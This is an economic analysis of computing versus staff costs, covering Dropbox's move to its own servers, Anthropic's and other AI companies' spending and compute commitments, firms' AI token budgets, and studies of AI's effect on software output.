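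The British study also contains direct evidence of firms switching from buying computers to renting them. Firms that adopted the cloud cut their investment in information technology per employee by 42 percent. The fall was 48 percent among older firms, but young firms, which grew most, showed no clear change. Many young firms may have had no servers to replace and instead used the cloud to do things they would otherwise have gone without.

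### Dropbox's return to its own machines

Renting a machine by the hour costs more than owning one if it is always busy, so a successful company may eventually want to buy its own. Dropbox, the best-known example, kept its users' files on Amazon's machines from its start in 2007 until 2015, when it began moving most of them to its own. Ewens and colleagues quote one of its vice-presidents, who explained the move by saying that cloud companies are in business to make a profit.

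According to Dropbox's *S-1* (2018), the filing for its stock market listing, the company paid its outside supplier of data centres $92.5 million less in 2016 than the year before, and spent $53 million more on its own equipment, buildings and support. The net saving was $39.5 million, or 43 cents for every dollar cut from its payments to the supplier. In 2017, its costs fell by another $35.1 million.

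Measured against its 2015 costs, the move saved Dropbox $39.5 million in 2016 and $74.6 million in 2017, or $114 million in total. Fortune (2018) reported a saving of about $75 million over two years, but that is the saving for 2017 alone. Part of the total is probably the end of double payments, since Dropbox ran both systems during the move. But its customers were storing more all the time, so its rent would have gone up if it had stayed.

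Revenue growth did more than the move to improve Dropbox's profits, though the move is sometimes credited with transforming them. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, rose from 33 percent in 2015 to 54 percent in 2016, which Dropbox attributed to the new infrastructure and a 40 percent rise in revenue. Without the $39.5 million saving from the move, the margin would still have reached 49 percent.

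Dropbox was unusually well suited to owning its servers. Stored files take up space day and night, so its machines never stood idle as a restaurant guide's would between meals. Dropbox was also very large, and its capital expenditure from 2015 to 2017 totaled $219 million, though not all of that was for servers, and it leased other equipment.

A small company could not expect the same result. If it also saved 43 percent of its rent by owning its machines, but had to hire ten engineers at $150,000 a year each to run them, it would need to have been paying about $3.5 million a year in rent to break even. A start-up with Andreessen's $1,500-a-month bill would save less than $8,000 a year, not enough to pay one engineer for a month.

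Even Dropbox did not leave Amazon completely. Data Center Knowledge reported that Dropbox had its own data centres in California, Texas and Virginia but kept using Amazon to serve customers from more places. *Improving infrastructure efficiency for growing demand in the age of AI* (Yakovlev, August 2026) described Dropbox's engineers as still planning, running and replacing the company's own hardware, and the replacements are a recurring cost. In one recent quarter, with revenue slightly down, Dropbox reported that its gross margin fell from 83.1 to 80.2 percent while it was renewing its data centres.

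## What AI companies' accounts show about compute and pay

Dropbox bought its own machines once it was large enough to keep them busy. Anthropic spends far more on computing than Dropbox ever did but still rents almost all of its machines. Compute made up about 53 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, a very high share for a software company. The share was about 72 percent a year earlier, when its compute bill was a quarter as large.

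### Spending at three AI companies in 2025

Epoch AI divided the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic into research compute, inference compute, staff and everything else. Research compute covers training models and the experiments that lead up to training. Inference compute runs the finished models for users.

| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
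|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) | $4,100 million (42%) |
| Inference compute | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) | $2,700 million (28%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) | $2,900 million (30%) for staff and everything else |
| Everything else | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) | |
| **Total** | $314 million | $312 million | $9,700 million |
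| **Compute's share** | 57% | 62% | 70% |

MiniMax spent almost four times as much on compute as on staff, and Z.ai almost three times as much. If the budget includes only those two inputs, as in the cost-share formula, compute's share is 79 percent at MiniMax and 73 percent at Z.ai.

Both Chinese companies were still small businesses with large research programmes. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the nine months its accounts cover, and Z.ai had $27 million in the six months covered by its own. An AI company with many more customers could divide its spending quite differently, even if it did the same research.

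The Chinese figures, from stock market filings, are fairly reliable. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total spending by adding an expected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion, both from press reports. A reported gross margin of 40 percent meant that serving customers cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI counted all of that as compute.

Later figures suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion was slightly low. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Its revenue figures imply about $2.0 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter. Tully reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) that Anthropic took in 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute that quarter, so compute must have cost about $3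 billion. That brings the total for the year to about $7.4 billion.

Staff may have accounted for a larger share of AI research costs a few years earlier. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that research staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four models from 2020 to 2023. The nearest equivalent for the Chinese companies is staff's share of combined spending on staff and research compute, which is 25 percent at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. Those percentages would be even lower without the employees who don't do research. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier figures cover single models, all from American companies, and Chinese companies may pay less.

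### OpenAI's 2025 results

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, which left an operating loss of almost $21 billion. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, these figures come from journalist Ed Zitron's reporting on the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified.

Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. Half is therefore a reasonable first guess at compute's share. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI also rents machines from other companies, or lower, because some of its payments to Microsoft may be for things other than computing. The reported figures don't list pay separately, so they can't show how OpenAI divided its budget between machines and staff.

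### Anthropic's operating costs

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, appeared on October 26, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. The two filings show the company's budget much more clearly than the press reports Epoch AI had to use.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating costs were the sum of the two, $16.979 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, or 53 percent of that total.

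The net loss for the same half-year, $80.7 billion, is the wrong figure for estimating costs because most of it was not money spent. Anthropic had sold investors notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in the notes' value as a loss to the company. Adding the net loss to revenue would make compute look like only 9 percent of costs.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other periods. The operating loss for early 2025 comes from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and the third-quarter compute figure from Sacra.

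| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs | $3.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All other costs | $0.9 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
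| **Compute's share** | 72% | 53% | 56% |

From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, compute costs rose 3.8-fold and all other costs rose almost ninefold. Compute's share of total costs therefore fell, even though this was one of the fastest increases in compute spending that any company has reported.

The other costs include an unusual item, $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, according to the amendment as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without these charges, compute would have been 64 percent of third-quarter costs. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit that excludes both donations of this kind and pay in shares. On that basis, compute's share of costs still fell over the year, from about 77 percent in the first half of 2025 to 61 percent in the first half of 2026,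 then rose to 68 percent in the third quarter.

The recovery was partly due to higher prices. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute, half of the quarter's compute bill, came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The actual premium is not public. If it was 50 percent, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion more than it would have under multi-year contracts, and compute's share would otherwise have been 52 percent, slightly below the first half's. A premium of only 13 percent would be enough to account for the whole operating loss.

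### Research and serving customers

Most of Anthropic's compute went to research. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be 27 percent of the bill.

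Kahn also reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research. That can't be right, because its total compute bill was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including pay. If so, and if all the compute not used to serve customers went to research, about $6.5 billion of it was compute. The remaining $3.2 billion would have paid for researchers, data and other things.

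The cost of serving customers rose 135 percent over the year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period. The serving cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about 88 cents in early 2025 to 15 cents in early 2026. Serving customers also took a smaller share of the compute bill, down from about 44 percent to 27 percent, even though there were many more customers.

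This explains much of the fall in compute's share of costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Research has no such link to revenue. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use it, so a company can keep increasing its research compute as long as investors or customers fund it. In 2023, Anthropic had revenue of $41 million and spent $433 million on compute.

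### What Anthropic's staff cost

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Their stock pay can be roughly estimated from the gap between the company’s adjusted and ordinary operating results, which consists of stock pay and non-cash donations. The gap was $2.3 billion in the first half of the year. The adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15 percent (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), which implies a gap of about $3.1 billion. Subtracting the $2.0 billion for matched donations leaves roughly $1.1 billion of stock pay.

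That is about $210,000 per employee for three months, or more than $800,000 a year, on top of salary. The median US software developer earns $136,000 a year. The average doesn't show how unequally Anthropic distributes its shares, and the accounting value of a share can differ greatly from what an employee sells it for.

Even so, staff cost much less than compute. Anthropic's other costs in the third quarter, excluding the matched donations, were about $5.7 billion. Even if all of that had gone to employees, at more than $4 million a year each, compute would still have cost 1.7 times as much. If salaries and benefits averaged $500,000 a year per employee, which is a more realistic guess, staff would have cost about $1.8 billion in the quarter including shares, and compute would have made up 85 percent of the combined cost.

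Competition for the best-known researchers has pushed some pay far above these averages. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account, and Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate. Even a $100 million bonus, though, would have paid for less than one day of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

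If Anthropic hired a hundred researchers on those terms and spread the cost of each over four years, its payroll would rise by $2.5 billion a year. Compute's share of total spending on compute and staff would fall from 85 to about 80 percent. Extremely high pay for a small group therefore slows the shift towards compute a little, but a broad rise in pay would matter more. Paying each of the 5,300 employees another $500,000 a year would cost slightly more than hiring the hundred researchers.

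Higher pay can also raise staff's share of the budget even if a company hires no more researchers. Anthropic's other costs rose ninefold in a year when its stock became far more valuable, so part of the increase probably bought no extra work. That part can't be separated from new hiring, marketing and donations in the available figures.

### Why the bill rose while computing got cheaper

The growth of a compute bill is the growth in the amount of computing multiplied by the change in its price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year. Its data on chip sales, discussed earlier, show performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year, so the price of a given amount of computing falls to about 67 percent of its old level each year. The cost of training should therefore grow by

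5 × 0.67 = 3.4 times a year

The margin of error on the price estimate gives a range of 3.0 to 3.7, which is close to the yearly growth in the leading companies' compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute bill has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The match is partly luck. The fivefold growth figure covers training leading models, but the companies' bills also cover experiments and serving customers. The price estimate is for buying chips, but Anthropic mostly rents them. The price of renting the same chip rose in 2026, so cheaper computing did less to hold down Anthropic's bill. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 4.8 times as much on compute as a year earlier, which is faster growth than usual, and its expensive short-term contracts must have contributed.

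Estimates for single training runs show slower growth. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of the chips and energy used to train 45 leading models had risen 2.4-fold a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found faster growth for the largest models, equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* used Epoch AI's database and found that the cost of the most expensive run to date rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. At 3.4-fold a year, it would have risen more than fiftyfold.

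Missing data could explain much of that gap. Epoch AI can estimate a run's cost only if it knows roughly which chips a company used and for how long, and companies disclose less about their newest models. The companies may also be putting more of their compute into experiments and less into any single run. In either case, Poleg's chart is a poor measure of a company's total spending on compute.

Compute's share of a company's budget rises only if spending on compute grows faster than other costs. If a company starts by spending equal amounts on compute and staff, and its compute bill grows 3.4-fold each year while its payroll doubles, compute's share of their combined cost rises from 50 to 74 percent in two years.

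A payroll can't easily grow 3.4-fold a year. A company can order five times as many chips if it has the money and the suppliers have the stock, but it may not find five times as many people with the right skills. It could also pay its existing staff several times as much, as some AI companies have to some extent. Economic models try to answer the separate question of whether more compute can make up for having fewer researchers.

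Growth at this rate can't last indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the training compute of leading models. Because chip prices are falling, the industry's spending on chips is rising more slowly, about 1.7-fold a year. For a while, the leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply by taking chips from other users or moving them from serving customers to training. After that, their use of compute can grow only as fast as the supply.

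### Who owns the machines

Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, who was surprised it was so small. Its compute and infrastructure expense was almost 19 times as much. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other suppliers own most of the machines Anthropic uses, so the capital expenditure on those machines appears in the suppliers' accounts.

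Axios put the AI-related capital expenditure of the largest cloud and internet companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. That averages about $350 billion per half-year, more than 700 times Anthropic's capital expenditure over the same length of time. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's compute bill for a full year would still be less than 6 percent of the $700 billion.

The other 94 percent of the machines aren't necessarily idle, because the cloud companies have many other customers and use a lot of the capacity themselves. Timing also makes the gap look larger. Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of servers that last five years and rents them to an AI company for $3 billion a year. In the first year, the supplier's capital expenditure is more than three times the AI company's rent. Over five years, the AI company pays $15 billion, 50 percent more than the servers cost. If suppliers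 buy more machines every year, their capital expenditure will be well above their customers' rent even when every machine is in use.

The risk is that the customers stop paying before the five years are over. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three smaller companies that rent out computing power, fell more than 30 percent in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

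Some of the machines belong to companies created only to hold them. Capefearadvisors describes one that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Because lenders financed the chips and Anthropic pays to use them over time, Anthropic's capital expenditure can stay very small even when suppliers buy chips specifically for it.

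Anthropic has begun to take on more of this role itself. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic arranges the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, before interest. Tully wrote that Anthropic is also buying some of the chips, and estimated that chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost. Buying this equipment outright would sharply increase Anthropic's capital expenditure and slow the growth of its rent, without changing how much computing it uses.

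Anthropic's compute suppliers also invest in it. Amazon put $8 billion into the company between 2023 and 2025, and Google and Microsoft have made large investments too. All three sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and those sales bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic can spend the money Amazon invests on renting Amazon's computers, and investors who look only at Amazon's cloud sales could mistake that spending for independent demand.

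### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports have given at least seven totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, from $441 billion to $895 billion. The totals differ mostly in what they include.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The non-cancellable 70 percent of the $630 billion below | Tully |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from the main suppliers, without chip leases | Kahn |
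| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Commitments in the October prospectus, added up by supplier | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment, including short-term ones | Rijo |

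Not all of this money was firmly committed. In an article on the draft prospectus, Parekh listed up to $150 billion of the $750 billion total as still under negotiation. This amount is probably for the same later capacity that Forlini counted as signed. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for contracts that Anthropic could still end or that depend on conditions not yet met. That leaves about $682 billion without such terms.

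The $895.4 billion is the most complete total, but it covers payments up to 2045. Sacra reports that $447.5 billion of it is due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year. The $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 is the most useful figure for judging the near future. It is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

### Renting without being able to leave

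The studies of start-ups and young factories found that renting was valuable largely because companies could stop. A non-cancellable contract removes that benefit, because Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the machines, much like an owner who has already bought them. An owner can sell unwanted machines, but a tenant can only try to rent them to someone else, if the contract allows it, and probably at a time when other AI companies also have machines to spare.

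In return, Anthropic gets a lower price and a guaranteed supply. An example shows why it might want both kinds of contract. Suppose a company is equally likely to need 100 or 40 units of compute next year. A unit costs $1 under a non-cancellable contract and $1.50 at short notice.

| What the company does | Cost if it needs 100 | Cost if it needs 40 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to 100 units | $100 | $100 | $100 |
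| Rents everything at short notice | $150 | $60 | $105 |
| Commits to 40 and rents the rest at short notice | $130 | $40 | $85 |

The mixture is cheapest because the company commits only to what it will need in either case. The example assumes that short-term machines are always available. In a shortage they may not be, so a company that needs compute to train its next model may commit to more than it is sure it will use.

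Anthropic is moving towards long-term commitments for its compute. It expects Anthropic Direct to replace short-term capacity with long-term capacity that costs less per unit. But this will also make its bill harder to reduce if demand falls. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have revenue of $67.8 billion over the next year, less than the $69.8 billion it has to pay on its commitments, so its revenue needs to keep growing to cover them.

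At the end of September, it also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the next year's commitments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The share sale would be one of the largest in history, but even at the top price it would raise slightly less than one year of commitments.

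Some large contracts are more flexible. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total $45 billion, but Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, so counting the full $45 billion greatly exaggerates its obligation. However, SpaceX would be most tempted to cancel when computing is scarce and another customer offers more, which is also when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace the machines.

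Anthropic's own customers have much more freedom. Kahn reported that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a fifth of what it owed on its compute commitments over the following year. To reduce this mismatch, it has been offering large customers cheaper tokens for signing non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A customer that accepts takes on some of Anthropic's risk and turns part of its own software budget into a fixed cost.

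## What firms' spending records show about AI tokens and engineers

Most firms that buy AI spend little on it. In October 2026, the median American business in the payment company Ramp's records spent about $16 per employee, while the top 1 percent typically spent about $10,200. In studies of programmers, AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code written, but the number of finished programs has grown much less.

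### Buying work by the token

A firm that rents a server still needs someone to write a program for it. A firm that buys AI tokens is also paying for computing, but it gets a bug fix, a test or a new feature that it might otherwise have paid an engineer to write. The token bill counts as compute in a software budget even when it covers work that used to be part of the wage bill.

Only a small part of the price of tokens pays for the machines that do the work, about 15 cents of each dollar at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Much of the rest helps pay for research and Anthropic's staff. So a firm that replaces an engineer's work with tokens is partly paying engineers at another company, as it would if it bought a finished program.

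### Spending per employee

Ramp provides company cards and software for paying bills, so it can see what its customers buy. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 2026) covers more than 70,000 American businesses. According to TechInformed, its measure of AI spending includes subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented GPUs. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the figures for October.

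The table compares these sums with the cost of a senior software engineer, which the investor Tunguz estimates at $224,000 a year including benefits, or about $18,700 a month.

| | AI spending per employee per month, June release | October | October figure as a share of a senior engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,200 | 55% |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 | 4% |
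| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 0.1% |

The increase followed a flat summer. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) put July's figures for AI spending per employee at $7,400 for the top 1 percent of firms and about $650 for the top 10 percent.

In June, Ramp wrote that even the top 1 percent of firms spent less than half an engineer's typical monthly salary on AI per employee. That is true only if the engineer earns more than about $179,000 a year. AI spending per employee in the top 1 percent equaled two-thirds of the median American developer's pay in June and 90 percent in October.

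Ramp also compares AI spending per employee with an engineer's salary, but many employees are not engineers. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If that share holds at a top firm where half the staff are engineers, it spends about $14,700 a month on AI for each engineer, which is more than the median developer earns. Ramp's conclusion that almost no firm spends as much on AI as on an engineer's salary may therefore be wrong for some of the heaviest spenders.

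But some of that money isn't spent on writing software. A start-up that sells a chatbot buys tokens to answer its customers' questions, and an AI developer may rent GPUs to train its own model. Neither expense is much help in estimating how many tokens an engineer needs.

Ramp's customers aren't typical of American business. The top 1 percent, a few hundred firms, account for 80 percent of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in Ramp's data, and they are mostly technology, finance and technical companies backed by venture capital. Ramp may also miss tokens that firms buy through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because it counts a fairly narrow list of AI suppliers.

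In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (Atlanta Fed, 2026), more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in all of 2026. Ramp's median in June comes to $137 a year, so the two sources agree about ordinary firms. The top tenth of firms in the survey planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee. Ramp's figure for its top tenth comes to about $7,300 a year, but it appears to describe the middle of that group, whereas $2,800 is the bottom.

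### Why bills rose while AI got cheaper

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Bills can still rise because firms use far more tokens and keep moving to better models. Uber, the ride-hailing company, divides its own AI bill into six parts:

total bill = people × sessions for each person × turns in a session × requests in a turn × tokens in a request × price of a token

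Only the last part is a price. The middle three have grown with coding agents, AI systems that read files, write and run code, and correct their mistakes. An agent may send dozens of requests to the model for one task, and each may include much of the conversation and code so far.

Suppose a chatbot uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while an agent fixes a bug with 40 requests of 50,000 tokens each, or 2 million in all. At $10 per million tokens, the answer costs 2 cents and the bug fix costs $20. If the price then falls by 90 percent, the bug fix still costs $2, a hundred times what the answer cost at the old price.

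Kharazian reported that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month, while spending on tokens in October rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. If the price fell equally at both, customers bought 27 to 29 percent more tokens than the month before. (The average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so suppliers may have cut their prices by less than 21 percent.)

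The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling, so a firm that was happy with last year's results could now pay much less for them. Many customers don't save this money, because they want the newest models. The leading models accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

Uber has limited its spending on AI agents even as use has grown. From February to August 2026, the number of employees using the agents each week rose sevenfold and their requests rose 9.4-fold, so requests per user grew by about a third. Total spending has been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell 34 percent from its peak and the cost of a session fell 52 percent.

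*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) describes how Uber cut the cost of each unit of AI use. Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models and shows engineers the running cost of each session. It also limits the text a session can carry to 400,000 tokens and, because engineers often pause for more than five minutes, stores that text for an hour instead of five minutes. The headline is slightly misleading, because Uber's total bill still rose between February and August.

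### The Nvidia team and Uber's cap

The best-known claim that AI costs more than staff comes from Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes him as saying that for his team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees."

Catanzaro's team at Nvidia is a poor guide to ordinary software budgets. He leads research on graphics, speech recognition and simulation, and one of his projects is building Nvidia's Nemotron AI models (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). That makes his budget much more like an AI developer's, where compute also costs more than pay. His compute bill also depends on whether Nvidia values the chips at production cost or at the price a customer would pay. Catanzaro told Goldman that he can't get as many chips as he wants because Nvidia has already sold them.

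Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested much higher token spending for engineers in general. According to Tom's Hardware, he said he would be "alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, so his remark is closer to advertising than to evidence about what level of spending pays off.

Axios also cited Uber, whose chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget. But a firm can exceed a small budget and still spend little compared with its payroll. Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

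Uber has since limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month, although Fortune (2026) described the limit as $1,500 per employee. Willison calculated that two tools would cost up to $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the $330,000 median pay package for an Uber engineer in the United States. Most engineers presumably spend less than the maximum, so even at Uber, which is known for its AI bill, staff still cost far more than tokens.

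### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main estimates use the 564 who were active for at least three months. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

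He and colleagues estimated how much of the doubling was due to AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and was about 46 percent higher at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the doubling came from increases that all developers had at the same time. Better models and automated reviewers could explain those increases, but so could pressure to meet the target.

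Even the 46 percent estimate is uncertain. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use more AI. The gain was 44 percent in code collections started since 2022. In older ones it was 12 percent, which could have been due to chance.

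Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. This evidence is weaker than it looks because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Faults can also go unnoticed because many make a program harder to maintain without causing an immediate failure.

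Other organisations have had the same difficulty. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that writing code with AI had added to the burden of review, and those who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on AI spending, had a lot of new code and was pushing its engineers hard to use the tools.

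### More code and few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at later stages too. They combined records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. For each of more than 100,000 developers who adopted a tool, they found a similar developer from the same week one year earlier and compared how the activity of the two changed.

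The study covers tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting them.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
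| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Excluding AI agents that work alone, commits rose 140 percent and releases rose 30 percent. The usual summary exaggerates the contrast a little because its figure for coding activity, a 180 percent rise, includes those agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of those agents on releases, because those agents can't release software.

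Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. Suppose a release takes ten days of coding and ten days of other work. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the release takes 12 days instead of 20, so a team can produce 67 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could only double its output. Raduchel's older estimate is that programming rarely makes up more than 10 percent of the cost of a system. At 10 percent, free code would let the same budget build only 11 percent more systems.

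With this matching, anything else that changed over the year could look like an effect of AI. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI and by confirming that the two groups had similar trends before adoption. They relied mainly on public projects, so their results may not apply to software that companies write for internal use.

Counting releases is also crude, because a release may contain one small fix or a year's work. If AI lets developers put more into each release, the 30 percent figure understates the gain. But data from four app marketplaces give little sign of a large hidden benefit. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. More of the new apps also fail to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the extra apps are mostly poor or people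 have not discovered them yet.

### How much an engineer's tokens have to achieve

A token budget pays for itself if

*g* × *V* > *T* + *R*

where *V* is the monthly value of an engineer's work without AI, *g* the proportion by which tokens increase it, *T* the token bill and *R* the cost of any extra work for colleagues. Suppose the engineer's work is worth exactly the $18,700 a month that the engineer costs, and ignore *R* for the moment.

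| Monthly token budget | Increase in useful output needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $856, the average at He and colleagues' company in April 2026 | 5% |
| $3,000, Uber's limit for two tools | 16% |
| $9,350, Huang's half of an engineer's cost | 50% |
| $10,200, spending per employee in Ramp's top 1% | 55% |

If 46 percent more pull requests meant 46 percent more useful work, a firm could justify spending up to $8,600 a month on tokens for each engineer. The limit would be $5,600 if useful work rose by 30 percent, as releases did, and $2,600 if it rose by 14 percent, the lowest of He and colleagues' estimates. Their company spent $856, so its tokens were probably worth the cost even if most of the extra pull requests had little value. Spending as much as Ramp's top 1 percent is much harder to justify with the average engineer's gain.

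If colleagues spend ten hours a month checking one engineer's extra code, at about $117 an hour, the break-even point for an $856 budget rises from 5 to 11 percent. A firm can avoid this cost by checking less, as the company in the study partly did, but it may then have to spend more on fixing faults later.

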